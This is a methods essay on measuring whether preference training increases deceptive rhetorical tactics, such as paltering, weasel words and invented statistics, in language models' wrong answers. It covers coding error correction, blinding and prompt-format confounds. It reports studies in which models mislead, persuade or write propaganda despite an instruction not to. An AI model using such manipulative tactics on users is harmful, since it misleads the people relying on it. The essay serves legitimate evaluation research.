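Suppose that a tactic occurs 0.5 times per 100 words on average, and that each occurrence is independent of the others. An answer of L words then contains 0.005L instances on average. The number of instances follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of none is exp(−0.005L), and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−0.005L)

The lengths below are the averages that Lake and colleagues measured on contested questions, while the tactic rate is invented.

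| Model and prompt | Average words | Chance of at least one instance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, template only | 37 | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 203 | 64% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 412 | 87% |

A study that records only whether an answer contains the tactic would find a 70-point gap between the first and last rows, although the tactic is equally dense in all three sets of answers.

The calculation treats every answer as if it had the average length. If half of the chat model's answers were 112 words long and half were 712, the average would still be 412, but only 70% of the answers would contain the tactic. Researchers therefore need the length of each wrong answer, not just an average over all answers.

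A rate per 100 words removes the effect of length when a tactic is spread evenly through the text, but it is misleading when the tactic occurs once per answer. If every answer opens with exactly one appeal to experts, the rate is 2.7 per 100 words in 37-word base model answers and 0.24 in 412-word assistant answers. Training would appear to have cut the tactic by 91%, although every answer still contains it once. Paltering has no meaningful rate per 100 words, because it depends on what the whole answer leaves out. Padding an answer also lowers the rate of invented statistics without making them less misleading.

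The average rate also depends on how it is calculated. A five-word answer with one unsupported claim has a rate of 20 per 100 words, so very short answers can dominate an average of the answers' individual rates. Dividing total instances by total words avoids this but gives long answers the most weight.

Instead of assuming that a tactic either accumulates with length or doesn't, researchers can estimate this from the data with a regression:

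log(expected number of instances) = a + b·T + c·log L

T is 1 for the preference-trained model and 0 for the base model. If c is close to 1, the tactic's count grows in proportion to answer length, and if c is close to 0, length has little effect. The coefficient b gives the difference between the models at equal length, but only if their answers overlap in length. If few base model answers exceed 100 words and few assistant answers are under 300, b depends mostly on the assumed relationship between length and count.

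Adjusting for length, like using restyled examples, removes part of training's effect, so the unadjusted frequency is worth reporting too. Training can also lengthen answers for reasons other than human judges' preferences. Liu and colleagues found one such cause in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which pushes the model towards longer wrong answers. When they removed this division and another adjustment, wrong answers became substantially shorter.

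They found the same kind of division in five public implementations of PPO, the algorithm that Wen and colleagues used, although PPO's mathematical definition doesn't include it. A model trained with such code might use more tactics in its wrong answers simply because the code allowed those answers to get longer.

### How coding errors create a gap

Coders, whether human or automated, miss some tactics and see others that aren't there. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of answers with the tactic that the coder marks. Specificity (Sp) is the share of answers without it that the coder correctly leaves unmarked. If the true frequency is p, the coder will report

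q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term covers correct marks and the second covers false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A coder with those rates would mark a tactic as present in 30% of answers even if none contained it.

Now suppose that the true frequency is 30% for both models and specificity is 0.95 for both. The coder recognises 90% of the cases in the assistant's tidy answers but only 60% in the base model's messier ones:

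A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%

Base model: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 21.5%

The coder has created a gap of 9 points. Solving the equation for p removes it:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This gives 0.255 / 0.85 = 30% for the assistant and 0.165 / 0.55 = 30% for the base model. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language model judges, estimating both error rates from answers with known labels.

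The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the researcher pools the answers and uses the average sensitivity of 0.75 for both, the corrected frequencies become 36% and 24%, and the false gap grows from 9 points to 13. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that a shared correction can even reverse the sign of a comparison.

High overall accuracy does little to prevent bias in a comparison between groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug study with a true treatment effect of 1.0. An annotator that made random errors produced an estimate of about 0.62. Another annotator was more accurate overall but missed side effects specifically in the treated group, and it produced an estimate of 0.37. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts and concludes that the bias depends on how much the annotator's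 net error differs between the groups.

Different vocabularies are one likely cause of unequal sensitivity. Liu and colleagues searched mathematics answers for phrases that signal self-reflection. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "re-evaluate" and "verify again", which DeepSeek models never did, while Llama models tended to write "think again". A list compiled from one family's answers would therefore miss more cases in another's. Phrase searches can also produce false alarms. One solution said to increase a number and "check again", which was an ordinary step in the calculation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second detector, but it made mistakes too, particularly with long and complex responses, so they combined the two methods. Counting a case only when both methods find it reduces false alarms but misses more real cases.

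Differences in answer length also make error rates unequal. If a coder recognises each instance of a tactic 60% of the time, independently, it will mark an answer with one instance 60% of the time and an answer with three instances 94% of the time. Likewise, if each sentence independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an answer without the tactic will be wrongly marked 3% of the time if it has three sentences and 22% of the time if it has 25. If an assistant writes much longer answers than its base model, the coder's sensitivity and specificity will therefore probably differ between the two, even if it reads every sentence equally well.

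For the same reason, researchers must measure sensitivity on the unit they count. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle transactions, had a sensitivity estimate of about 0.2 for patterns of error but needed an estimate for individual turns, so it treats its corrected figures as rough illustrations. In one batch, its judge flagged nothing although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects, and the formula can't correct a count of zero.

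### What the correction costs

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1. With a divisor of 0.55, the margin of error nearly doubles even if the error rates are known exactly. Usually they are estimated, which adds more uncertainty. Suppose a person codes 100 of the base model's wrong answers and finds the tactic in 30, of which the automated coder had marked 18. The estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.78. Putting those two limits into the formula gives corrected frequencies of 45% and 23%.

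*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes uncertainty about coding error rates in its intervals. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs with known labels. The study resampled the papers and both error rates 10,000 times and applied the correction each time. A study of tactics could resample questions instead of papers, because several answers to one question are not independent evidence. The study of reviewers assumed the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs, which would be risky for answers from a base model and an assistant.

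In the case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the corrected estimate to replace direct human ratings. Using only the human codes gives an unbiased estimate, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out, but the estimate is noisy if the sample is small.

A researcher can combine automated and human coding. Suppose an automated coder finds a tactic in 21.5% of all the base model's wrong answers. In a random sample of 200, it marks 43 answers and a person marks 60. The difference is 8.5% of the sample, so the combined estimate is 21.5% + 8.5%, or 30%. The researcher repeats this for the assistant with a separate sample. The method doesn't require the automated coder's sensitivity to be constant, but it treats the human codes as correct.

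### How far people agree about tactics

That last condition is hard to meet. Liang and colleagues checked their automated judge, GPT-o3-mini, with 1,200 participants. They used 30 scenarios, and ten people judged whether each answer contained a given tactic. Krippendorff's α measures agreement among the participants, and Cohen's κ measures agreement between the judge and the majority. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

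| Tactic | Agreement among people (α) | Judge and majority (κ) | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70.0% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90.0% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83.3% |

The human raters barely agreed with one another. For weasel words, the judge matched the raters' majority label in 25 of 30 cases, but one label was so common that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, as calculated from the κ of 0.21. Even the best result was 27 matches out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%.

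The definitions may explain part of the disagreement. The judge's instructions listed "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so an honest admission of uncertainty could count as evasion. Participants saw only the user's question and the reply, but to recognise paltering they would often have needed to know what the assistant had left out.

Liang and colleagues report that the judge always matched the majority when at least 80% of the participants agreed. This is reassuring about clear cases, but a count also includes doubtful ones. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning and agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced these participants.

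*Machine Bullshit* doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of its coding, overall or separately for answers from before and after RLHF. The 9-point gap in the worked example is about as large as the increases the paper found on BullshitEval, so unequal coding errors could in principle explain those increases. The increases on Marketplace are probably too large to be explained this way.

### Hiding which model wrote the answer

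Coders who expect assistants to be manipulative may look harder for tactics in an assistant's answers. The usual precaution is blinding. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two clinically trained experts coded 60 responses without knowing the experimental condition or the codes that language models had assigned to them.

Readers can sometimes tell from the text what kind of model wrote an answer, even when the model's name has been removed. An answer that begins "Hello!", puts its points in bold and ends with an offer of further help looks like a chatbot's, while one that breaks off or drifts into a second question looks like a base model's. An automated judge can detect the same signals, and some judges are known to favour their own output.

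A script can remove greetings, markdown and closing offers from both sets of answers before anyone codes them. This works for tactics that depend on specific claims, such as appeals to unnamed experts. It is riskier for empty rhetoric, which often appears in openings and closings. Having another model rewrite all the answers in one style would hide their origin better, but it could add or remove the tactics that the study counts. A study could measure how much the cleaning affects each tactic by coding a sample of answers both with and without the script's changes, using different coders for the two versions.

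Researchers can also test the blinding by asking coders to guess which model wrote each answer. If each model wrote half the answers, accuracy near 50% suggests that the blinding worked. If coders guess correctly 90% of the time, they could usually tell which model they were reading, and their expectations may have influenced the counts.

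## Using the same prompt or the same light training on both models

Careful coding can give a sound tactic frequency for each model, but separating the effect of training from that of format still requires running at least one of the models in a second format. Let T be the preference-trained model, B its base model, c the chat template and f a plain-text prompt that gets B to answer. Adding and subtracting p(T, f), the tactic's frequency when the trained model receives the plain prompt, splits the observed gap:

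p(T, c) − p(B, f) = [p(T, c) − p(T, f)] + [p(T, f) − p(B, f)]

The template part, in the first bracket, compares the same weights in two formats, while the shared-prompt part, in the second, compares two sets of weights under one prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T appeals to unnamed experts in 42% of its wrong answers in the chat template and 28% under the plain prompt, while B does so in 18% under the plain prompt. The gap of 24 percentage points is then made up of a 14-point template part and a 10-point shared-prompt part. With 200 independent wrong answers in each condition, the 95% margin on those 10 points is about 8 points either way, so estimating the split takes a lot of data. Both parts also depend on the same estimate of p(T, f), so if chance makes it 5 points too high, the template part is 5 points too small and the shared-prompt part 5 points too large.

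### What the two parts mean

Training contributes to the 14 points that might be attributed to format, as well as to the other 10, because the template would not affect T in this way without training. For example, a model could learn to appeal to experts whenever its input contains the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and otherwise write exactly as it did before. Training would have caused the entire gap, but the shared-prompt part would be zero and the template part would be the whole gap.

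The shared-prompt part can also contain effects that no user would see, because a plain prompt may put the chat model outside the conditions it was trained for. For example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went on to make up a second question when Butt and colleagues gave it plain labels. If T gives a valid answer 98% of the time in its template but only 70% of the time under the plain prompt, the frequency p(T, f) describes a model that is partly malfunctioning. Researchers should therefore report the share of valid answers and their length for every combination of model and format.

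The gap can be split the other way too, by running the base model in the chat template:

p(T, c) − p(B, f) = [p(T, c) − p(B, c)] + [p(B, c) − p(B, f)]

If p(B, c) is 20%, the models differ by 22 points in the template and by 10 under the plain prompt. Neither figure is the true effect of training, because the size of that effect depends on the format. This dependence is called an interaction, and here it is 12 points. In the bargaining study by Shapira and colleagues, the base models' advantage was about the same whichever format the two models shared, which suggests the interaction there was small. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding four frequencies for a rhetorical tactic.

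There is some evidence that the prompt alone can change a chat model's style considerably. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had GPT-3.5-turbo continue human-written texts, once with a short instruction and once with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023. With the long prompt, the style of its continuations was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short one. The weights were the same both times. (The instruction to continue the text also moved from the system prompt to the end of each text, so the long prompt may not account for the whole shift.)

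### Each model in its own format

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, made a comparison in native formats as a side experiment. They had noticed that Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, tends to use philosophical vocabulary when somebody asks it an open question such as what fascinates it. They wanted to know whether the base model did the same. When they put the questions in the chat template, Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced "token-level gibberish". They therefore dropped the template, wrote "Answer the following question. Question:" before each question, and drew 50 samples for each. The shares of responses that contained each word were:

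| Word | Base model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
| understanding | 16% | 34% |
| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
| reality | under 9% | 31% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |
| meaning | under 9% | 25% |

The gibberish may occur because the template's special tokens have their own entries in the model's vocabulary, and if they never appeared in pretraining, the model hasn't learned what they mean. Not every base model will produce gibberish, since some developers include instruction data in pretraining. When one does, p(B, c) can't be measured, which leaves only the split that uses p(T, f).

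Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that later training amplified a vocabulary the base model already had, but they acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effects of training and format. The plain prompt also ends with the question and has no label to show where an answer should start, so the base model may have continued with more questions. If only half of its outputs were answers and the rest never contained "experience", the rate among answers would be 30%, close to the chat model's 35%. The same assumption would raise "philosophy" to at most 18%, still well below the chat model's 34%, so this problem could explain some rows of the table much more easily than others.

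They say they would have liked to run a control that prompts the base model with a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format. The base model would probably produce more usable answers, but the chat model would still be in its template, so the comparison would still change both the model and the prompt format. Giving the chat model the plain prompt as well would be useful and would take only one more run.

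Native formats are reasonable for describing how a chatbot, as people use it, differs from a base model with a particular prompt, but the measured difference can't be attributed to training.

### The same example answers for both models

A researcher who wants to measure the shared-prompt part can write a few example questions and answers and give them to both models. For the chat model, there are at least three ways of doing this:

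- remove the chat template and send the same plain text that the base model receives. The input is then identical, but it is a format the chat model may handle badly;
- keep the template and present each example as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user turn and the answer in an assistant turn. The chat model is in a familiar format, and the examples look like its own previous answers;
- paste the entire plain prompt into one user turn. The chat model may then treat the examples as material to comment on, and begin with a remark about them.

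Using the first two together makes it possible to separate the effect of the example answers from that of the template. Let c + e stand for the template with the examples as earlier exchanges, and f for the same examples in plain text. Then

p(T, c) − p(B, f) = [p(T, c) − p(T, c + e)] + [p(T, c + e) − p(T, f)] + [p(T, f) − p(B, f)]

If T's rate is 34% with the examples in its template, the hypothetical 24-point gap has three parts. Adding the examples lowers the chat model's rate by 8 points, removing the template lowers it by another 6, and 10 points remain between the two models when both are given the same text.

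Even those 10 points may not reflect different habits, because the same examples can influence one model more than the other. A simple model of copying shows how. Suppose that a model's own rate for a tactic is h, the rate in the example answers is s, and the model's rate after seeing the examples is a weighted average of the two:

p = (1 − k)·h + k·s

where k is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the model copies. Let both models have the same habit, h = 30%, but let k be 0.6 for the base model and 0.2 for the chat model. (Blevins and colleagues found a difference in this direction in replies to a conversation partner.) The results would be:

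| Tactic rate in the example answers | Base model | Chat model | Apparent effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 24% | +12 points |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 100% | 72% | 44% | −28 points |

So giving both models the same examples can create a gap in either direction, even if the models would otherwise use the tactic equally often. Plain examples make preference training appear to increase use of the tactic, and rhetorical examples make it appear to reduce it. The gap disappears only when the examples contain the tactic at the rate both models would have used anyway, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. Averaging over many prompts helps only if the prompts cover a sensible range of styles.

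### The same text to continue

Linguists can avoid example answers by giving both models the first part of a human-written text and comparing what they write next. This suits base models well, since pretraining teaches them only to continue text.

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, built two collections in this way, each from 12,000 English texts that included fiction, news, academic articles and blogs. They gave six models the first 500 words or so of each text and asked for about 500 more. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. They then used software to count how often each of 66 linguistic features appeared per 1,000 words. These features included passives without an agent, nouns made from verbs ("development"), and hedging phrases like "something like".

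The base models used the features at rates close to those in the human continuations, while the instruction-tuned models' rates were further away. For instance, instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives 1.5 to 2 times as often. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models in a dense, noun-heavy style and makes them worse at imitating other styles. Model size mattered much less. When a classifier used the 66 features to identify the source of a text, most of its errors were between two sizes of the same kind of model.

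Llama 3's base and instruction-tuned versions both joined clauses with "and" more often than people did and used fewer words such as "barely" and "nearly". Without the base models in the study, readers might have mistaken these traits for results of instruction tuning.

Milička and colleagues ran a similar test on texts in British English and compared whole styles instead of single features. They used six scales devised by the linguist Douglas Biber, each of which combines features that tend to occur together. For each scale d, they took the difference between the human continuation and the model's, averaged it over the texts, and divided it by a measure of how much human texts vary between their own first and second parts:

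b_d = mean(human continuation − model's continuation) / SE(second part − first part)

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. Each model's score is the length of the vector formed by its six values, and a low score means the model stayed close to the original style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best score. davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on a scale where nearly all the chat models shifted strongly towards more explicit references.

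In both studies, base models stayed closer to human style, but the two kinds of model did not receive exactly the same prompt. Base models received only the text, while instruction-tuned models were also told to continue it in the same style. Milička and colleagues explain that without this instruction, instruction-tuned models tended to summarise the text, rate it or answer questions in it. Part of the difference in style could therefore come from the instruction. Adding the same instruction to the base models' input would be an easy way to test this, since the human text would still come last and the base models would probably continue it anyway.

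Models also failed on some texts in these studies. Reinhart and colleagues dropped a text for all six models if any one of them refused or wrote fewer than 100 words, which removed about 31% of one collection and 20% of the other. The models are therefore compared on the same texts, but the results apply only to texts that all six could continue. Milička and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, and that these failures clustered around 7.5 on the scale for "overt expression of persuasion", towards its persuasive end. Someone looking only at the average score might have concluded that instruction tuning made the model more persuasive.

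That scale is built from grammatical features such as infinitives, conditional clauses and verbs like "must", so it suits a study of rhetoric less well than it sounds. A recipe full of instructions might score highly, and an invented statistic in a plain sentence would hardly affect the score.

More importantly, continuing a text is a different task from defending an answer. The opening 500 words already set the subject, the speaker's opinion and the amount of rhetoric. If a newspaper column is full of anonymous experts, a model that imitates well should add more of them, so a high count would show skill at imitation rather than the model's own habit. There is also no correct answer to check a continued short story against. The system prompt that Milička and colleagues used even told the models that the text did not need to be factually correct, so fabrication was part of the task.

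The difference between base and tuned models also varied with the type of text. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode with the chat version, the style of fiction shifted most on two of the scales, while press and academic texts barely changed. They acknowledge that completion mode is only a rough stand-in for a base model, because the model used had also gone through RLHF. An answer to a factual question is more like an academic text than a romance, so an average over all genres may overstate how much the style of wrong answers changes.

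Researchers who supply the opening words of a defence of a wrong answer could instead write the first half of the argument, but the count would then depend heavily on the tone of what they wrote.

### Light fine-tuning of the base model

Another solution is to train the base model just enough to answer questions in a chat template. This is small-scale SFT in which the researcher, rather than the developer, chooses the example answers.

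*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to compare base models with one another. It tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. Developers train their chat models on different and often secret data, so the study started from 22 pretrained models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. It fine-tuned each one on the same 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. Training made three passes through the examples in batches of 16, or about 1,875 updates, and changed only a small set of added weights. Each model then wrote 30 messages of about 200 words on political issues, and almost 26,000 people took part in the experiment that measured the messages' effect.

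The same training did not make all the models equally able to do the task. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message up to three points, one each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Larger models scored higher, and once the analysis controlled for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant. Message length and the shares of moral and emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. Larger models may therefore have seemed more persuasive largely because they produced a proper argument more often. A study of tactics that fine-tuned its base model and assumed all the answers were valid could similarly mistake a difference in task completion for a difference in rhetoric.

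Before the main experiment, the same team tested whether the choice of training data mattered. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets (OpenOrca, ShareGPT and GPT-4 Alpaca) and compared the results with Meta's own chat version. Among 2,325 participants, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the four models. They take this to mean that the dataset has little effect and that 10,000 examples are enough to match Meta's training on this task.

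This result offers limited reassurance for research on rhetoric, partly because the test may have been too small. If 450 people saw messages from each model and their opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on the 100-point scale (both assumed figures), the margin of error on a difference would be about 3 points, or about half the main study's average effect of 5.8. Also, as with quality scores, equally persuasive messages can differ in rhetoric. The datasets affected length at least somewhat, since Hackenburg and colleagues preferred GPT-4 Alpaca partly because its messages were closest to 200 words.

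A more basic problem is that all three datasets consist largely of answers by OpenAI's chat models, which had already gone through preference training. The pilot study therefore compared models fine-tuned on chatbot prose with each other and with a finished chatbot. Meta's preference training may have added no persuasiveness, or the fine-tuned models may have picked up the effects of preference training from OpenAI's answers.

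Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, repeated the approach with conversations instead of single messages. They fine-tuned open models on 100,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues. Among these models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a 1.83-point rise in persuasion. Among chat models that developers had trained in their own ways, the rise was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in later training can evidently hide this association. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

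Uniform training works well in both studies because every model compared gets it, so any rhetoric in the training answers goes into all of them. When a base model is compared with a finished assistant, only the base model gets the training, so the style of the researcher's training answers affects only one side of the comparison. This is carry-over again, but from thousands of training answers, which are harder to check than three in a prompt.

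Neutral training answers can't solve this, because none exist. Even a model trained on a thousand answers that never appeal to experts learns something about rhetoric, namely to avoid such appeals. Removing refusals from the training data also affects the comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues did this, which was sensible for their purpose, but a base model trained this way may confidently answer questions that the assistant declines. The comparison would then include wrong answers from the base model on topics where the assistant gave no answer.

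A researcher can at least measure the influence of the training answers, for example by training the model on two versions of the same set, identical except that a fifth of the answers in one version mention experts. If 10% of the model's wrong answers mention experts after training on the version without these mentions, and 26% do after training on the other, then each additional percentage point of mentions in the training data adds 0.8 points to the rate in the wrong answers. An effect that strong would make any single estimate of the gap between the base model and the assistant hard to defend.

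### The same training for the assistant too

Fine-tuning both T and B on the same answers would treat the two models alike, as in the persuasion studies. Both would have the same format and final stage of training. But that stage may also undo some of what preference training did. If T's rate falls from 42% to 20% after fine-tuning on plain answers, and B's rate is 14%, the remaining gap of 6 points could mean that preference training had little effect or that the new training erased most of it. Using as few examples as possible reduces this erasure. In Lambert's exercise, a small base model needed only a few hundred steps to start giving concise answers, so 1,875 updates may be more than necessary.

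It is safer to do the light fine-tuning first and then add the training whose effect you want to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. After the UltraChat stage, they tested two additions, separately and together. One was further fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other was a reward model, trained on over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's opinion. At each turn the chat model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

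Imitating persuasive conversations did not significantly change persuasion (+0.26 points). Choosing replies with the reward model raised it by 2.32 points and added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Since both conditions shared the same earlier training and format, neither UltraChat's style nor the prompt can explain the increase by itself. This is some of the best-controlled evidence that rewarding persuasion changes what a model writes. But it covers all the conversations, not just wrong answers, and the models had instructions to persuade. Selecting replies with a reward model also leaves the chat model's weights unchanged, so it only approximates preference training. Like Wen and colleagues' comparisons of two reward signals, the experiment measures the effect of a reward that the researchers chose, which may differ from the effect of a developer's preference training on a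 released assistant.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Askell and colleagues proposed a way to keep the effect of their 4,600-word prompt without including it every time, which they called context distillation. The base model first receives the prompt C and a question q, and the researcher records the probabilities it assigns to possible answers y. A copy of the model then receives the question without the prompt, and training adjusts its weights until it assigns similar probabilities. The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

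Σ_y P_B(y | C, q) · log [P_B(y | C, q) / P_copy(y | q)]

In practice the training works token by token, because nobody can list every possible answer.

This has two advantages for a comparison with an assistant. First, the answers come from the base model itself, so the prompt is the only outside text that influences them, and a researcher can read three or fourteen example conversations closely. Second, the copy can learn to answer inside the chat template. The training would put q in the template, and the template's tokens would then acquire a meaning even for a model like Qwen3-1.7B-Base. After that, T and the copy could receive exactly the same input.

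But identical input doesn't remove the original confound. If the distillation is perfect and f is the prompt that went into it, the copy in the chat template behaves exactly as B did under the plain prompt, so

p(T, c) − p(copy, c) = p(T, c) − p(B, f)

With the numbers from the start, the difference is 42% − 18% = 24 points, the same as before. The format now appears equal, and the split would have no template part to report, but the result still depends on the example answers in f. Distillation has moved those answers from the prompt into the weights, where a reader of the study can't see them. An imperfect distillation gives a somewhat different number, especially if the practice questions differ from the test questions, but there is no reason to expect that number to be closer to the effect of preference training.

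Letting a judge pick which of the prompted model's answers to train on amounts to a small round of preference training, so it adds the same risk as selecting example answers by their benchmark scores.

The table lists what each design keeps the same for both models and which differences it does not separate from the effect of preference training.

| Design | Held fixed | Left confounded |
|---|---|---|
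| Each model in its own format | Test questions | Template, example answers and every other difference between the prompts |
| Same example answers in plain text | The entire input | How strongly each model copies; the chat model's unfamiliarity with the format |
| Same example answers, as earlier exchanges in the template for the chat model | Content of the examples | How strongly each model copies; the template |
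| Same text to continue | Topic, opinion and opening style | Any instruction that only the chat model receives; familiarity with the task, which isn't defending an answer |
| Light fine-tuning of the base model | Chat template | Style and length of the training answers |
| Same light fine-tuning of both models | Chat template and final training data | How much of the preference training survives; different responses to the same data |
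| Context distillation of the base model | Chat template or bare question | Style of the distilled prompt; errors in the distillation |
| Same lightly tuned model with and without a chosen reward | Starting weights, template and earlier training data | Nothing from the format, but the result applies to the researcher's reward and not the developer's |

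## Measuring how far a result depends on the prompt

None of these designs completely removes the prompt's influence, so a study of rhetoric should also estimate how large that influence is. Several recent studies have counted persuasive techniques in the same model's text under different prompts. They give an idea of how large the influence can be, although they used chat models and did not single out wrong answers.

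### Asking one model for different rhetoric

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied how often chat models use persuasive techniques without being asked. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, mental health, politics and education. A language model played the user in 15 different styles, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 played the assistant. In half of the 6,000 conversations, the assistant was told only to give the next response. In the other half, it was told to give a persuasive response with the goal of convincing the user.

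Gemini 2.5 Flash then coded the assistants' turns using a list of 40 techniques. With the neutral prompt, it found logical appeals in 68.9% of turns and framing, such as presenting a situation in a more positive light, in 34.3%. The request to persuade raised framing by 18.4 percentage points and logical appeals by 8.4. Reflective thinking, asking questions that get the user to think the matter over, dropped by 17.6 points to 3.7%. The shift in framing is large compared with the differences between models. GPT-5, which stood out for its framing under the neutral prompt, used it only 8.3 points more often than average.

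The exact size of each shift is uncertain. The coder could name at most three techniques per turn, so as framing became more common, the coder may have left out reflective thinking in turns that contained both. The persuasive prompt also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information and told it to consider tone and structure, so the 18.4 points are the effect of the whole prompt, not just the request to persuade.

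Changing a single word in a prompt can change the persuasive tactics a model uses. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 12 chat models to prompts that asked for either "emotional" or "rational" arguments on subjects such as the death penalty. Four judges checked 517 answers for six principles of influence, counting a principle as present if at least three of them saw it. Most models appealed to authority or to what other people do when asked for rational arguments. When asked for emotional ones, most rarely appealed to authority and relied more on sympathy and on the reader's wish to be consistent.

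Less predictably, the emotional prompts also produced more words associated with reasoning and insight, and the rational prompts produced more words associated with anger. The judges did not code any answers to prompts that didn't ask the models to persuade, so we can't tell from the study whether the emotional or the rational prompts moved the models further from their usual behaviour.

Rhetoric can also change when the prompt only assigns an opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model was told to maintain one of these positions or was assigned none. It introduced new facts or examples in 73% of conversations without an assigned position, 88% when arguing "too far" and 98% when arguing "not far enough". When arguing "too far", it hedged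 in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two conditions, and changed the subject in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%.

Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the "too far" position conflicts with the model's tendencies, though they acknowledge that good arguments for it may be scarcer. Either explanation matters for studies that assign both models a wrong answer to defend. A model may hedge and change the subject because the assigned claim is hard to defend, and a different claim could produce different tactics.

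### When a prompt reverses the order of two models

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave three chat models 1,000 thesis statements taken from news articles. One prompt asked for an article in the style of propaganda, and the other asked for an ordinary article. A classifier that agreed closely with human experts then labelled the results:

| Model | Labelled propaganda, propaganda prompt | Labelled propaganda, ordinary prompt |
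|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

GPT-4o wrote propaganda 22 points more often than Llama 3.1 with the first prompt and 14.4 points less often with the second. The table therefore shows that one model follows both instructions more closely than the other, but it doesn't show which is more inclined to propaganda.

Adding an instruction to the prompt doesn't always change the result. Jose and colleagues put a system message before the propaganda request telling the model to be factual and not to produce propaganda, but the classifier still labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda. A rule such as URIAL's ban on fake content might also have little effect if the example answers encourage the opposite.

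### Changes of format that ought not to matter

Prompts for base models usually don't request any kind of rhetoric. They differ in smaller ways, such as the labels, separators, and choice and order of examples. Most research on these details measures their effect on accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, the difference in performance between the best and worst formats. According to *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), they found differences of up to 76 points.

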